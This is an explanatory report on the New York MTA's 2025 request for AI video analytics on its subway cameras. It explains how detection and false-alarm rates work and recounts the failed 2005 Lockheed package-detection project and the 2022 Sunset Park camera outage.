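# The New York MTA's plan to analyze subway camera video with AI

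## What the MTA asked for in December 2025

On December 5, 2025, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York City's subways and buses and the region's commuter railroads, invited technology firms to describe how artificial intelligence could analyze live video from its cameras. It was interested in software that detects weapons, unattended bags and packages, and unsafe behavior, including dangerous crowding. Such software, called video analytics, examines camera images and reports objects or events in them. The local news site THE CITY reported the invitation on January 8, 2026, in *MTA Explores How to Use AI to Monitor Thousands of Cameras* (Martine, 2026).

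The MTA's *AI Video Analytics for Forbidden Objects, Unattended Items, Unsafe Behaviors* (2025) is a request for information (RFI), in which a public agency asks firms to describe what they can offer. An RFI awards no contract, and the MTA bought and deployed nothing through it. According to 6sqft's *MTA is looking into using AI to monitor transit system cameras* (2026), the agency had not yet deployed AI in its security surveillance. However, it had earlier contracted with the firm Awaait, whose AI software used the agency's cameras to monitor fare evasion, according to StateScoop's *Civil rights group ‘condemns’ NYC transit authority’s pursuit of AI video analytics*.

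The MTA is a public-benefit corporation, a body that a state sets up to run a public service outside its ordinary departments. The New York State Legislature chartered it in 1965. The MTA says its network serves 15.3 million people across 5,000 square miles in New York City, Long Island, southeastern New York State and Connecticut. The governor nominates its 17 board members, some on the recommendation of the city's mayor and the surrounding counties, and the State Senate confirms them. The board votes on many of the agency's large contracts.

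### From a request to a contract

An RFI often comes before a request for proposals (RFP), which is a call for priced offers that can lead to a contract. The State University of New York Research Foundation's *Request for Proposal Guidelines* make the usual distinction between the two. A buyer uses an RFI to give a preliminary description of its aims and ask what products exist, then uses an RFP to compare offers on cost and other factors and award the contract to the best value.

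The December request started none of the steps that the MTA's own rules require between those two points. Under the MTA's *All Agency General Contract Procurement Guidelines* (2022), the public notice of an RFP must include the criteria for choosing a winner. For a contract above $1 million, two-thirds of the board members in office must declare ordinary competitive bidding impractical or inappropriate at least thirty days before the award. The board's approval of the contract must also disclose the other proposers and the substance of their proposals.

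The same guidelines, though, let the MTA award a contract without competitive bidding to experiment with a technology, test it, or evaluate its reliability. Contracts above $1 million still require the two-thirds vote and the thirty-day wait, but not an RFP. These guidelines cover goods and software licenses; service contracts have their own. The MTA was asking about a trial of video analytics, so it could in principle move from the RFI to that trial without publicly inviting vendors to compete.

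The MTA did not commit itself very firmly to going further, writing only that the responses "may be used to shape" a future RFP. It used stronger wording in *Acquiring, Gateway and Orchestration Services* (2025), an RFI from later the same month that appears to be about payment processing, which it issued "in anticipation of conducting a formal solicitation process." Michael Kemper, the MTA's chief security officer, sounded more eager about the video project than the request did, telling Martine that the agency was looking to move forward as soon as it found something it was comfortable with. An unspecified number of firms had responded to the video request by the December 30 deadline. The next step was to review the responses, and there was no timetable for anything after that.

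### What the document contains

The MTA began by asking for information toward a "Proof of Value for a scalable technology solution." A proof of value is a small trial to show that a system is useful enough to buy, which is harder than showing that it runs. "Scalable" presumably means that the system could later be used with many more cameras. The MTA did not specify the trial's location, length, or budget, or what result would count as success.

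One of the system's three purposes was to identify weapons, firearms and other hazardous materials and objects. A camera can do only part of this, because it can record a gas can but not what is inside it, and it cannot record a gun under a coat. Another purpose was to recognize luggage, packages or other objects left behind for "extended periods," which the MTA did not define in minutes.

The remaining purpose is by far the broadest. The MTA wants to anticipate, detect and analyze incidents and "unusual or unsafe behaviors," such as sudden surges of people, the risk of a stampede, and "other actions based on the analysis of behavioral patterns." Later in the document, the agency restated the goal as detecting and predicting behavior that is unsafe or "anomalous." This purpose covers quite different tasks. Crowd density is the number of people per square meter of floor, so anyone can check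 a software estimate by counting the people and measuring the floor. Deciding whether a passenger is behaving anomalously takes judgment, and predicting that they are about to is harder still.

The MTA seems to have seen the difficulty, because it gave a large role to experts in behavioral science and psychology. These experts would define what counts as unusual or unsafe, interpret actions whose meaning depends on context, and check that the software's logic fits how people behave around each other. The agency said this work was meant to avoid false positives, reduce bias, and make alerts meaningful. It did not specify who would appoint the experts or how they would be certified. In the meantime, it had to ask firms to describe their ability to detect behavior that nobody had yet defined. This gap is forgivable in an RFI but would be a serious problem in a contract.

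The MTA said it made the request because monitoring by people is "manual, reactive, and resource intensive," and the limits of human attention support that claim. The National Institute of Justice's *Expert Panel Creates Investment Road Map* (2019) summarizes work by policing and security experts for the institute, which is the US Justice Department's research agency. It reports that one person can monitor at most ten video screens, and only superficially. A person can concentrate closely on only one feed at a time, and gets worse at it later in a shift. The MTA counted more than 15,000 cameras in its stations. At ten screens per person, watching all of them would take at least 1,500 people on duty at every hour of the day.

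From vendors the agency requested six kinds of information:

- their experience with large-scale video analytics;
- their capabilities in behavior detection, meaning software that flags actions or movements without identifying the person;
- their experience with public safety or transit systems;
- their approach to combining structured data (records with fixed fields, such as a timetable) with unstructured data (video, free text);
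- their experience with rules of thumb that draw on behavioral science;
- their way of governing AI models over time, which would normally include who approves a model, who checks it after installation, and when to replace it.

The MTA wrote that the responses would help it judge feasibility, scalability and cost-effectiveness. But the six items it asked for did not include a price or test results, so a firm could respond in full without disclosing how often its software is wrong.

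The request has two versions, dated December 4 and December 5, 2025, and reporters cited the later one. The two are the same in substance but have different deadlines. The MTA moved the vendor conference from December 8 to December 12, the last day for questions from December 11 to December 18, and the deadline for responses from December 29 to December 30. Firms had 25 days to respond under the final dates.

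There is also a puzzle about which cameras the MTA had in mind. In the paragraph that sets out the project, the agency referred to cameras on "public transit vehicles, specifically subway cars and buses." The figure of 15,000 comes later, as background, and it refers to cameras "across approximately 472 subway stations." These are different cameras in different places. Press accounts tended to run them together. 6sqft, for example, described a plan to monitor the system's 15,000 cameras and in the next paragraph put the cameras in subway cars and buses. (The true totals, and how many of the cameras anyone can watch live, are a separate matter with a history of their own.)

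The difference affects what the software could do. A camera inside a subway car doesn't cover the platform, stairs or mezzanine, where one would expect a surge or stampede to build. If the MTA meant only the vehicles, its own main example of unsafe behavior would mostly happen off camera. The text is ambiguous, but it's more likely that the MTA had the stations in mind too, and either wanted to start with vehicles or wrote loosely, because right after giving the station figure it described its objective as turning "this infrastructure" into something proactive.

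### What the document leaves out

Four omissions stand out, and they matter to different people.

The MTA set no target for accuracy. It wanted to avoid false positives but didn't say how many would be acceptable, and it didn't mention false negatives, where the software misses a real incident.

The MTA did not say how long it or a vendor would keep the video, the alerts and their accompanying clips, or whether a vendor could use the footage to train its products. Years earlier, the experts behind the National Institute of Justice summary had listed retention policies among the priority needs for this technology, along with an audit trail explaining why a given piece of information reached an officer.

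The MTA's request also didn't specify who would receive the alerts. The consequences could be more serious when the software alerts an armed police officer to a passenger's "unusual" movements than when the same software alerts a station agent to a forgotten suitcase. Much of the criticism in January was about this omission.

The MTA's request does not mention facial recognition, which is software that identifies people by matching a face in an image to a stored face. Martine noted this at the time. None of the MTA's three purposes requires facial recognition, but the agency did not rule out its use, either by the MTA or by anyone who might receive the video.

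The missing budget and recipients look like a matter of timing, since an RFI is a preliminary document, and a finished privacy policy would not be expected in one either. The MTA was more specific when it was ready to buy. In April 2026, its *Design-Build Services for Track Intrusion Detection Systems (TIDS) at Two Stations* (2026), for a prototype that detects people and objects entering the track area, gave a price range of $10 million to $50 million and a term of 730 days, and said alerts would go to train operators, station staff and control center personnel. In November 2026, *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people* (Khalifeh, 2026) described a later plan for cameras on the front of a train, which also had a budget and a recipient. The missing question about error rates is harder to excuse, because an RFI is a natural place to ask vendors for their test results and asking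 would be easy.

### How software gets from video to an alert

The MTA did not require a particular method, but most video analytics follows the same few steps. A suitcase on a subway car can serve as an example.

Video is a series of still images, or frames. Suppose the software sends ten of them per second to a detector. The detector is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers train it beforehand on many example images, some with suitcases and some without, that people have labeled. They adjust the numbers until the detector's answers match the labels. A detector trained only on images of clean, well-lit suitcases may do badly on a scuffed one half hidden behind somebody's legs under a flickering light.

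For each frame, the detector produces a set of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score, such as "suitcase, 0.83." The score usually runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't necessarily a probability. The share of rectangles labeled "suitcase, 0.83" that actually contain suitcases might be well above or below 83%, especially on cameras unlike those that supplied the training images.

Someone then has to choose a threshold. If it is 0.6, the software keeps the suitcase, which scored 0.83, and discards a dark shape that scored 0.4.

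So far the software has only processed single frames, which can't show that a suitcase has been there for five minutes. That requires tracking, which links a rectangle in one frame to the matching rectangle in the next, so that the system follows one suitcase over time instead of recording thousands of separate sightings. It tracks people as well. The system can then apply a rule, such as creating an alert if a suitcase stays put and no person comes within two meters of it for five minutes. (Both numbers are invented here, because "extended periods" leaves such details open.) Tracking can also introduce errors. For example, if a crowd blocks the view for ten seconds, the software may treat the suitcase as a new object when it reappears and restart the five-minute count.

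The alert goes to a person, typically with a still image or a short clip, who reviews it and decides whether to dismiss it, send somebody, or stop the train. Kemper described the technology as a tool to enhance human decision-making. In the National Institute of Justice summary, people also make the final decision on how to respond.

The other tasks begin and end the same way but differ in the middle. For a gun, the length of time hardly matters, but the system may require a detection in several consecutive frames so that one odd reflection doesn't raise an alarm. For crowding, it estimates how many people are in view and divides by the floor area. Unusual behavior is harder to detect. One approach is to train a detector on examples of specific actions, such as a fall or a punch. Another is to train on ordinary footage and flag whatever departs from it, but rarity is a poor guide to danger,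 since people in costume, people who use a wheelchair and people dancing are also rare. Some newer systems instead give a general AI model a clip and a written description of what to look for. This avoids collecting thousands of training images for each new task, but the model can still be wrong about whether a clip should trigger an alert.

None of these steps requires identifying anyone. Software can track a person from one frame to the next by position and clothing. Facial recognition would be separate software, though it could run on the same video.

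### Counting the errors

The software can fail in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert when the thing isn't there. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real event with no alert. Two measures go with them, and Google's teaching material on machine learning gives the standard definitions:

- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct: correct alerts divided by all alerts.
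- **Recall** is the share of real events that produce an alert: correct alerts divided by all real events.

A third number belongs to the world rather than to the software. The base rate is how often the event occurs among everything examined.

In an invented example, the software examines 100,000 short clips, and a gun is visible in 10 of them, a base rate of 0.01%. At a threshold of 0.5, the software gives an alert for 9 of the 10 clips with a gun. It also gives an alert for 999 of the 99,990 clips without one, or about 1%, because a phone, an umbrella or a drill looked enough like a gun.

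The system detects 9 of the 10 guns, so its recall is 90%. But only 9 of its 1,008 alerts are correct, so its precision is about 0.9%. The other 999 alerts are for objects such as phones and umbrellas. At thirty seconds per alert, reviewing them all would take a person over eight hours.

Now move the threshold. The numbers below are again made up, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Guns with an alert (of 10) | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
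|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 5,000 | 100% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 999 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 50 | 60% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 60% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real guns, and lowering it does the reverse. A better detector improves the whole table, but with any given detector the operator can only choose a row. The MTA's stated wish to avoid false positives is therefore not a specification. A vendor could satisfy it with the bottom row, where there are few false alarms but the detector misses seven out of ten guns. Human reviewers can dismiss false alarms but can't recover missed guns, because they see only what the detector flags.

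The example also shows why "99% accurate" is a nearly meaningless sales claim for this kind of work. Accuracy is the share of all clips that the software classifies correctly. At the 0.5 threshold, it classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 clips correctly, so it is 99% accurate, but its precision is below 1%. Software that never gave an alert would be 99.99% accurate. In a similar example from Google, an event occurs 1% of the time, and a model that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate but useless.

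The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. If the event were crowding on a busy platform and appeared in 1,000 of the 100,000 clips, software with the same 90% recall and 1% error rate on harmless clips would produce 900 correct alerts and 990 false ones. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 48% only because the event is more common. The MTA's three purposes are therefore likely to differ in difficulty even with equally good detectors, and a good trial result for crowding would reveal little about how well the software would work for guns.

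The number of cameras makes this worse. Suppose each camera produced only one false alarm per day, which at ten frames per second is one mistake in 864,000 frames. The 15,000 station cameras would still produce 15,000 false alarms a day, or more than ten every minute. A full deployment would need either a far lower rate or a large staff of reviewers, which the MTA hoped to avoid.

Precision and recall also depend on an agreed count of real events, which is easier to get for some tasks than for others. Reviewers can agree on whether an object is a gun, but they can't count instances of "unusual behavior" until the behavioral experts have defined it, so a vendor's accuracy figure for it would mean little before then. For unattended items, an alert that a suitcase has stood alone for five minutes can be correct, but nearly all such suitcases belong to somebody who forgot them, so software can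 have high precision at finding abandoned luggage and low precision at finding bombs.

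## 2005 to 2021: the first attempts to find unattended packages by software

The MTA first ordered software to find unattended bags in 2005, twenty years before it asked companies about such software again. On July 7 of that year, suicide bombers killed 52 people on three London Underground trains and a bus. According to the New York State Comptroller (2008), the state's chief auditor, the MTA then revealed that it had committed only $54 million of the $591 million it had budgeted for security projects, and it promised to speed up.

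On August 23, Lockheed Martin (2005) announced that the MTA had chosen it to lead a $212 million contract for an "Integrated Electronic Security System." The plan was to add 1,000 cameras and 3,000 sensors, according to METRO Magazine's *Anti-terror technology embraced by New York MTA* (2005). The London bombings sped up the project, but Katherine Lapp, then the MTA's executive director, said it had been in the works for more than a year.

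According to SecurityInfoWatch's *New York's MTA Announces Plan for $212 Million Security System*, the system was to include software that would set off an alarm at a command center when, for example, someone left a package on a subway platform. This would not have caught the London bombers, who kept their backpacks with them. It was better suited to attacks like the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, in which the bombers left their bags on the trains and got off.

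Lockheed had three years to finish. But in October 2005 it was still testing several "intelligent video" products (then the name for video analytics), including one from ObjectVideo, according to Security Systems News' *MTA gets a ticket to ride* (2005). The MTA and Lockheed therefore seem to have promised the package alarm in public before Lockheed had chosen the software for it.

### How software looked for a bag in 2005

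The MTA and Lockheed both declined to release details of the cameras and intelligent video, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Fatal Stabbing Shows Gaps in NYC Subway Surveillance*. Most products of the time, though, relied on a method called background subtraction, which goes roughly like this:

1. The software learns what the empty scene looks like. For every pixel it stores a typical brightness, averaged over many frames so that people walking through leave little trace.
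2. It subtracts this stored background from each new frame. Pixels that differ by more than a set amount are "foreground," and the software groups neighboring ones into regions.
3. It looks for a new region that is about the size of a bag and stays still.
4. It searches the preceding frames for the moving region from which the still one split off. That region is presumably the owner.
5. When the owner's region moves more than a set distance away, the software starts a timer. If the owner comes back, it cancels the timer. If the time runs out, it sends an alert.

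None of these steps involves recognizing a bag. The software only finds a patch of pixels that changed and stayed changed.

The stored background also has to keep changing, because lamps fail and floors get wet. In a simple version, the software moves it a small fraction, *a*, of the way toward the current picture at every frame:

new background = (1 − *a*) × old background + *a* × current frame

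The trouble is that a bag that stays put slowly becomes background too. Suppose that the camera supplies ten frames per second, that brightness runs from 0 to 255, and that a difference of more than 30 counts as foreground. Somebody leaves a bag that is 100 levels darker than the floor. Farther along, a lamp burns out and the floor beneath it gets 50 levels darker. After five minutes, or 3,000 frames, these differences remain:

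| Learning speed | Bag (starts at 100) | Floor under the lamp (starts at 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (*a* = 0.0005) | 22 | 11 |
| Slow (*a* = 0.0001) | 74 | 37 |

At the fast setting, the software correctly ignores the lamp but also loses the bag before a five-minute timer finishes. At the slow setting, it keeps detecting the bag but may also report the lamp. Raising the cutoff from 30 to 50 would fix this case, but the software would then miss any bag close in shade to the floor. Engineers had partial remedies, such as freezing the background under a suspicious region or comparing a fast-updating background with a slow-updating one. These help the software keep detecting the bag, but they don't distinguish a bag from a patch of shadow.

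### The same method on a crowded platform

For example, a woman standing in a group of six on a platform at 8:40 on a weekday morning might put a gray suitcase down beside a column and walk off without it a few minutes later. The software should send an alert once she has been gone for five minutes.

Trains arrive every four minutes, and before each one the crowd hides the suitcase from the camera for thirty seconds, so the suitcase is never in clear view for more than three and a half minutes. If the timer restarts whenever the suitcase is hidden, it never reaches five minutes and the software misses the suitcase. The engineers could let the timer run through the gaps, but then the software may keep counting after the woman has collected her suitcase and somebody else has put a bag in the same place.

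Finding the owner is also hard. Six people standing close together look like one large region, and when the suitcase separates from it, the software has little basis for choosing which of them owns it. If it picks a man who boards the next train, it starts the timer while the woman is still standing next to her suitcase. If it finds no owner, it can either ignore the suitcase or treat every ownerless region as suspicious, including the floor under the dead lamp.

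Many other things on the platform are also new and still, such as a man asleep on a bench or the light from a stopped train's windows on the tiles. When a cleaner moves a trash can two meters, the software falsely detects two objects, the can in its new position and a can-shaped patch of bare floor where the stored background still shows the can.

New York's platforms were close to the worst case for these errors, which would be rare in an empty corridor at night. *Cameras in the New York City Subways* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a magazine reporter who had spent months on the city's counterterrorism programs and found that most stations had ceilings only nine feet high, with columns every few yards. A camera that low points along the platform more than down onto it, so the nearest passengers hide whatever is behind them. Many stations also had no room for the servers the cameras needed, and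 the reporter called the power and air-conditioning for them a "nightmare".

### What the tests showed

By January 2008 the MTA had stopped work on part of the intelligent video. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that one element could not go forward because of difficulties "tailoring the software to conditions in the MTA environment." He added that the MTA's press briefings after the London bombings had created expectations that the agency might not meet.

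DiNapoli didn't name the element, but it was almost certainly the package alarm. In Security Today's *Walking Away From Security* (2009), MTA officials complained that the camera system had been unable to detect a backpack or briefcase on a station platform. Metro's *Subway security in disarray*, about DiNapoli's January 2010 audit, reported that a component for automatically detecting unattended packages had proved unworkable and was no longer part of the project.

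The audits don't include the number of test bags the software found or the number of false alarms it raised, so they don't show how badly it worked. DiNapoli's staff also relied on the MTA's documents and interviews without verifying them independently. The evidence that the MTA gave up on the feature is therefore good, but the evidence about why is much weaker. Crowds, columns and changing light would explain the decision, but so would a poor product or badly placed cameras.

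In April 2008, 400 of 1,400 software elements failed a test, a widely repeated figure that the New York State Comptroller reported that November. The test covered the software for managing video, controlling access to facilities and keeping the MTA Police Department's records, and it took place after the MTA had shelved the troublesome part of the intelligent video. The result therefore reflects badly on the system as a whole but doesn't show how well a camera could find a suitcase. The figure may also make the system's problems sound worse than they were, since MTA officials decided that only four of the 400 failures needed fixing before work could proceed.

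The project had other problems. The MTA had never imposed common technical standards on its operating agencies, which were reluctant to adopt new ones. It had planned to use New York City Transit's fiber-optic cable, but about 84,000 feet of it was broken or had deteriorated early, so the MTA leased lines from Verizon. Lockheed also had to connect the camera and access software to the police records software, which nobody had attempted before, according to Gartner, a consultant to the MTA. In August 2008, when the whole project was due, about half of the planned 2,166 cameras were in place.

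The expected cost rose from $265 million to $453 million over the same period, nearly half of the increase coming from facilities that the MTA had added. (Some press accounts give $591 million as the original price. That was the budget for the entire first phase of the MTA's security program, which also paid for things like strengthening bridges and tunnels against explosions.)

### The lawsuits

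On April 24, 2009, Lockheed asked a federal court in Manhattan to declare the MTA in breach of the contract. The MTA countersued and terminated the contract for default.

Lockheed said the MTA had kept it from doing the work. The company argued that its contract guaranteed access to one of four East River tunnels for at least 55 hours each weekend, but that there was no schedule for this access. It said it was losing $3 million a month while key staff waited, according to a New York Post report quoted in Second Avenue Sagas' *Lockheed, MTA butt heads over security contract* (2009). Kabak's *Subway safety suffering, says DiNapoli* (2010), citing the comptroller's audit, reported that several of the rooms meant for Lockheed's equipment had leaks and too little electricity, and that none had a network connection.

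According to the New York State Comptroller (2011), the MTA blamed Lockheed's performance, alleging that the company had failed in its design work, mismanaged its subcontractors, missed deadlines and not provided the software maintenance or training it owed. Security Sales & Integration also reported allegations that the system had repeatedly failed tests and that Lockheed had falsely reported progress.

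Both accounts could be true: the contractor could have written bad software and also been denied access to tunnels. *Lockheed, MTA Can't Nix Dueling Claims Over $300M Project* (Zanki, 2014) reports that in September 2014 the judge refused most of each side's attempts to dismiss the other's claims, because important facts were still in dispute. A non-jury trial began that October. Howard Safir, a former New York police commissioner, testified that the system "does not even come close" to meeting its requirements and in many respects did not function at all, according to Law360. A week later the judge criticized both parties for their roles in the project.

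The case went to trial, and the judge has had it under consideration since December 2014. Lockheed Martin (2026) was still awaiting a decision in its quarterly report for the period to June 28, 2026. The company put the contract's total value at $323 million, of which the MTA had paid $241 million. The MTA is seeking about $190 million in damages and Lockheed about $95 million. Lockheed also said that its sureties, the firms that had guaranteed its performance, investigated and concluded that the termination was improper. Their conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because a surety generally has to pay if the contractor defaulted.

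A ruling would probably settle little about package detection, because the dispute is mostly about access, schedules and software integration. A judge could decide all of it without considering whether any product available in 2005 could have found a briefcase in a rush-hour crowd.

### What the MTA built afterward

The MTA continued the project with other contractors. By January 2010 it had $59 million left and had told the comptroller that this was not enough to finish, according to ABC News' *Security Program for NYC Subways in 'Disarray,' State Comptroller Report Finds*. Two months later, *Security Cameras in the New York City Subways* (Schneier, 2010) quoted a New York Times report that nearly half of the subway's 4,313 security cameras did not work because of faulty software or construction problems.

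The New York State Comptroller found that by October 2010, the MTA and the New York Police Department (NYPD) had installed 561 cameras at three of the busiest transit hubs, with live video going to a police command center. Intelligent video also survived in some form. By early 2011, one of the MTA's operating agencies had received nearly all of its "intelligent video cameras and other electronic intrusion devices." The wording suggests that these cameras were meant to detect people entering restricted areas. Background subtraction can do this much more easily than it can find unattended packages, because a closed tunnel is empty most of the time. Anything person-sized that appears is worth an alert, and the software doesn't have to identify an owner or track how long an object has been left.

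The expected cost of the electronic system eventually reached $516 million, and completion was due in June 2014, according to a later audit by the New York State Comptroller. Damage from Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of the subway in October 2012, delayed completion by another three years, according to DNAinfo's *MTA's Electronic Security System Delayed 3 More Years by Sandy, Report Says* (2014).

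### The suspicious-package statement of September 2021

On September 13, 2021, the MTA (2021) announced that all 472 subway stations now had security cameras. At the top of the press release, it wrote that New York City Transit, its subway and bus agency, could now "Identify Suspicious Packages Across Segments of the Subway System in Real Time." This sounds like what Lockheed had failed to deliver.

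In the text underneath, the MTA made a smaller claim. It explained that some cameras send live video to the subway's security center while others only record, and that "some of the live cameras" let staff spot suspicious packages and other activities that need a response. It compared this to the Lower Manhattan Security Initiative, a police surveillance network from the years after September 11. The MTA named no software, vendor or stations, and gave no accuracy figures.

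This was probably done mostly by people watching screens. Anyone watching live video has "the ability to spot" a package, so live video alone would make the statement literally true. The word "suspicious" also suggests human judgment, since software of the 2005 kind can at best establish that a package is unattended. And in December 2025 the MTA described its monitoring as manual and asked vendors how to recognize objects left behind, which would be odd if it had already been doing this automatically for four years.

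The other possibility is that a few stations had older software running on their live cameras. 6sqft reported in January 2026 that the MTA had not yet deployed AI in its security surveillance, but the agency might not count background subtraction as AI. If those stations did run such software, the MTA has had a small working trial of its own, and the error rates from it would be more useful than most of what a vendor could send.

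### What newer software does differently

Current systems usually use a trained detector to look for suitcases and people directly in each frame, instead of starting from the empty scene. This removes many of the errors on the imaginary platform. A dark patch of floor doesn't look like a suitcase. The detector labels the sleeping man "person" and draws a separate rectangle around each of the six people in the group, so the software has a better chance of picking the right owner.

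A detector can instead miss objects it has not learned to recognize. COCO, a public collection of labeled images often used to train detectors, has categories for backpacks, handbags and suitcases but none for cardboard boxes. Background subtraction would at least detect a box. Some designs therefore combine the two methods, using background subtraction to find anything new in the scene and the detector to rule out people.

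Tracking has also improved. A modern tracker can compare appearance as well as position. It turns each rectangle into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same suitcase produce similar lists. When the crowd clears after thirty seconds, the software can match the gray suitcase to the one it detected before and let the timer continue. This works less well for black backpacks, which look much alike.

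The newest addition is the vision-language model, which takes both images and text. An operator can ask it whether anybody nearby seems to be looking after the bag. This helps in cases that a distance rule gets wrong, such as when a man reads a map five meters from his luggage but keeps glancing back at it. Running such a model on every frame from thousands of cameras would be expensive, so a sensible design would send it only the candidates picked out by the detector and tracker. Operators would not be alerted to a bag if the model wrongly dismissed it.

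Better software cannot detect a suitcase hidden behind a column. It also cannot distinguish a forgotten bag from one whose owner has asked a stranger to watch it, because the two look the same. According to the official evaluation published in 2025, abandoned objects were still among the things that newer software detected poorly in French stations in 2024, with live cameras and ordinary passengers.

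Vendors can honestly report far better results than that, because this software is often tested on short staged clips. Suppose a vendor films twenty three-minute clips, and an actor abandons a bag in each one. The software finds 19 of the bags and raises one false alarm, so its precision and recall are both 95%. But one false alarm per hour of video is 24 a day for each camera. If someone abandons one bag a week in view of a real platform camera, the same software would produce about 168 false alarms for each bag, and its precision would be below 1%. A staged test can still measure recall reasonably well if the clips include crowds, but measuring false alarms takes days of ordinary footage from the buyer's own cameras.

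## 2020 to 2026: cameras throughout the system, and which can be watched live

While the MTA and Lockheed waited for a ruling, the MTA kept adding cameras. In 2020 Sarah Feinberg, then interim president of New York City Transit, found a type of camera that was much cheaper than the traditional kind and quicker to install. Two hundred of the 472 stations gained coverage in a year, and the last station got its cameras on September 11, 2021, according to the MTA. The agency did not define coverage, so a station could presumably count as covered with a few cameras that missed most of the platform.

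In September 2022 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that every subway car would get two cameras, at a total cost of $5.5 million, according to the MTA (2022). A $2 million federal grant would pay for 5,400 cameras on 2,700 cars and about 3,800 more in stations. The other $3.5 million would buy 7,310 cameras for the remaining 3,655 cars, or about $480 per camera. Hochul said nobody would monitor the new train cameras live and they would serve as a deterrent and a source of evidence, according to ASIS International's *NYC Invests in Subway Car Surveillance to Soothe Rider Concerns*.

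The MTA expected to finish installing cameras in subway cars in 2025. Kemper reported that 93% to 94% of cars had some sort of camera in November 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *MTA's plans for camera installation in subway cars* (2024). By March 2025, all of the more than 6,000 cars had one, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Enhanced safety and security measures in the transit system* (2025).

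### Where the figure of 15,000 comes from

The request for information mentioned more than 15,000 cameras, but the MTA's total for its whole network is about nine times as large. Most of the difference is buses. In March 2025 the MTA (2025) gave federal regulators this breakdown for New York City Transit:

| Location | Cameras |
|---|---|
| Station platforms and mezzanines | over 16,000 |
| Subway cars | over 16,000 |
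| Buses | 69,000 |
| Total | about 101,000 |

The station count is consistent with the 15,000 cameras in the request. Audacy's *Audit finds that MTA security equipment lacks regular maintenance* reports that an MTA spokesperson, responding to a state audit, also counted more than 15,000 cameras in stations and "thousands more inside subway trains." The figure was probably only slightly out of date by December 2025. Martine applied it to the entire transit system and the subway cars, but stations and subway cars alone had more than 32,000 cameras.

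If the MTA really meant only subway cars and buses, the project would involve about 85,000 cameras.

The MTA had over 135,000 cameras across all its agencies in April 2025, up 13% since February 2024, according to its *Safety & Security Committee Meeting* (2025). A year later the MTA (2026) reported over 145,000, but its figures for the separate agencies add up to only about 135,000: 100,000+ for New York City Transit, 17,000+ for the Long Island Rail Road, 16,000+ for Metro-North and 2,000+ for bridges and tunnels.

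The MTA most likely updated the total but not the breakdown, since the breakdown matches the previous year's total. The agency also reported installing 10,000 "new or upgraded" cameras since May 2025, exactly the difference between the two totals. If it added all of these to the old total, 145,000 is too high, because upgraded cameras replace existing ones. New York City Transit may instead have had about 110,000 cameras, which the MTA loosely rounded to "100,000+".

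### The Sunset Park outage

On April 12, 2022, Frank James threw smoke bombs and opened fire on a rush-hour train as it approached the 36th Street station in Sunset Park, Brooklyn. James, who pleaded guilty the following year, shot ten people. Another 19 suffered other injuries, but nobody died. Police looking for the gunman found that the video streams from 36th Street and two neighboring stations, 25th Street and 45th Street, were down.

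Acting MTA Inspector General Elizabeth Keating published a report on the outage that December. She found that all three streams had failed at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, April 8, almost four days before the attack, according to NBC New York's *MTA Camera Outage Started Days Before Subway Shooting*. Staff took about a day to notice. A switchboard operator then reported the problem to an inbox that nobody in the group responsible for the equipment was assigned to read, according to Gothamist's *MTA had 'significant problems' in camera system oversight* (2022). Somebody had also muted the alarms from the failed cameras. Employees from other units tried and failed to restore the video over the weekend. The responsible group learned of the outage on Monday, April 11, and started repairs that morning, but had not finished when James attacked on Tuesday.

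Keating found no evidence of sabotage and could not establish the technical cause. She attributed the delay to understaffing, poor training, confusing reporting procedures and inadequate maintenance. She recommended enough staff to meet the agency's own repair standards, better training and communication, and a proper schedule for preventive maintenance, which the MTA had been doing "on an ad hoc basis," according to Newsday.

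The MTA had first given Congress a different account. Its chair, Janno Lieber, wrote in a letter quoted by ABC7 New York that technicians had been trying to fix a fan since April 7 and had replaced it on the morning of April 8. He said the cameras kept working until April 11 and failed as technicians were installing new communication hardware. By that account, the outage was less than a day old when the shooting started. The inspector general's date is more credible because it came from a later investigation that drew on 40 interviews and a failure time recorded to the minute. Lieber was still defending the response in April 2025, when he told board members that technicians had been working on the problem and that the cause was "a technical reality, not out of neglect." That is fair to the technicians who worked on it on Monday, but it doesn't explain the delay over the weekend.

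Richard Davey, then president of New York City Transit, called the findings "unfair and misleading" and said 99.6% of streaming cameras were working that morning. Both sides could be right. Gothamist reported that roughly half of the subway's 11,000 cameras streamed video at the time, so 0.4% would be about 22 cameras. That many failures would hardly matter if they were scattered across the city, but at three consecutive stations that depended on one network, they meant nobody could watch any of the three live.

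The MTA also argued that other cameras had made up for the loss. It gave police 36 other video perspectives, according to NY1 (2022), and Davey said working cameras had captured four photos of James. Detectives could use footage from another station to trace James's movements, but that footage would not have helped software detect a gun or a stampede at 36th Street, which would have required a working camera there at the time.

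By the time of the report, New York City Transit had introduced a formal procedure for reporting faults and begun moving to better software for tracking repairs, according to Audacy's *MTA report finds camera failure began days before Brooklyn subway shooting* (2022). Davey was less receptive to hiring more people, and called the recommendations on staffing, maintenance and training "business decisions" that would take money from other areas.

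### How many cameras work

The MTA's later figures for the share of cameras in service are all close to 99%. Kemper told board members in April 2025 that it was almost 99%. That July, Demetrius Crichlow, Davey's successor, gave an average of 98% to 99% for New York City Transit in a letter answering federal regulators' questions about safety (Crichlow, 2025). With over 100,000 cameras, between 1,000 and 2,000 are therefore out of service on an average day.

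The MTA may not know this precisely. In December 2025, ten days after the agency issued its AI request, board member Andrew Albert asked whether a broken camera alerts anybody. Lieber answered that staff are notified if the camera can be viewed live, but otherwise find the fault at a scheduled inspection, according to the MTA's *Minutes of the Safety Committee Meeting* (2025). A camera that only records could therefore be broken for weeks while the MTA still counts it as working.

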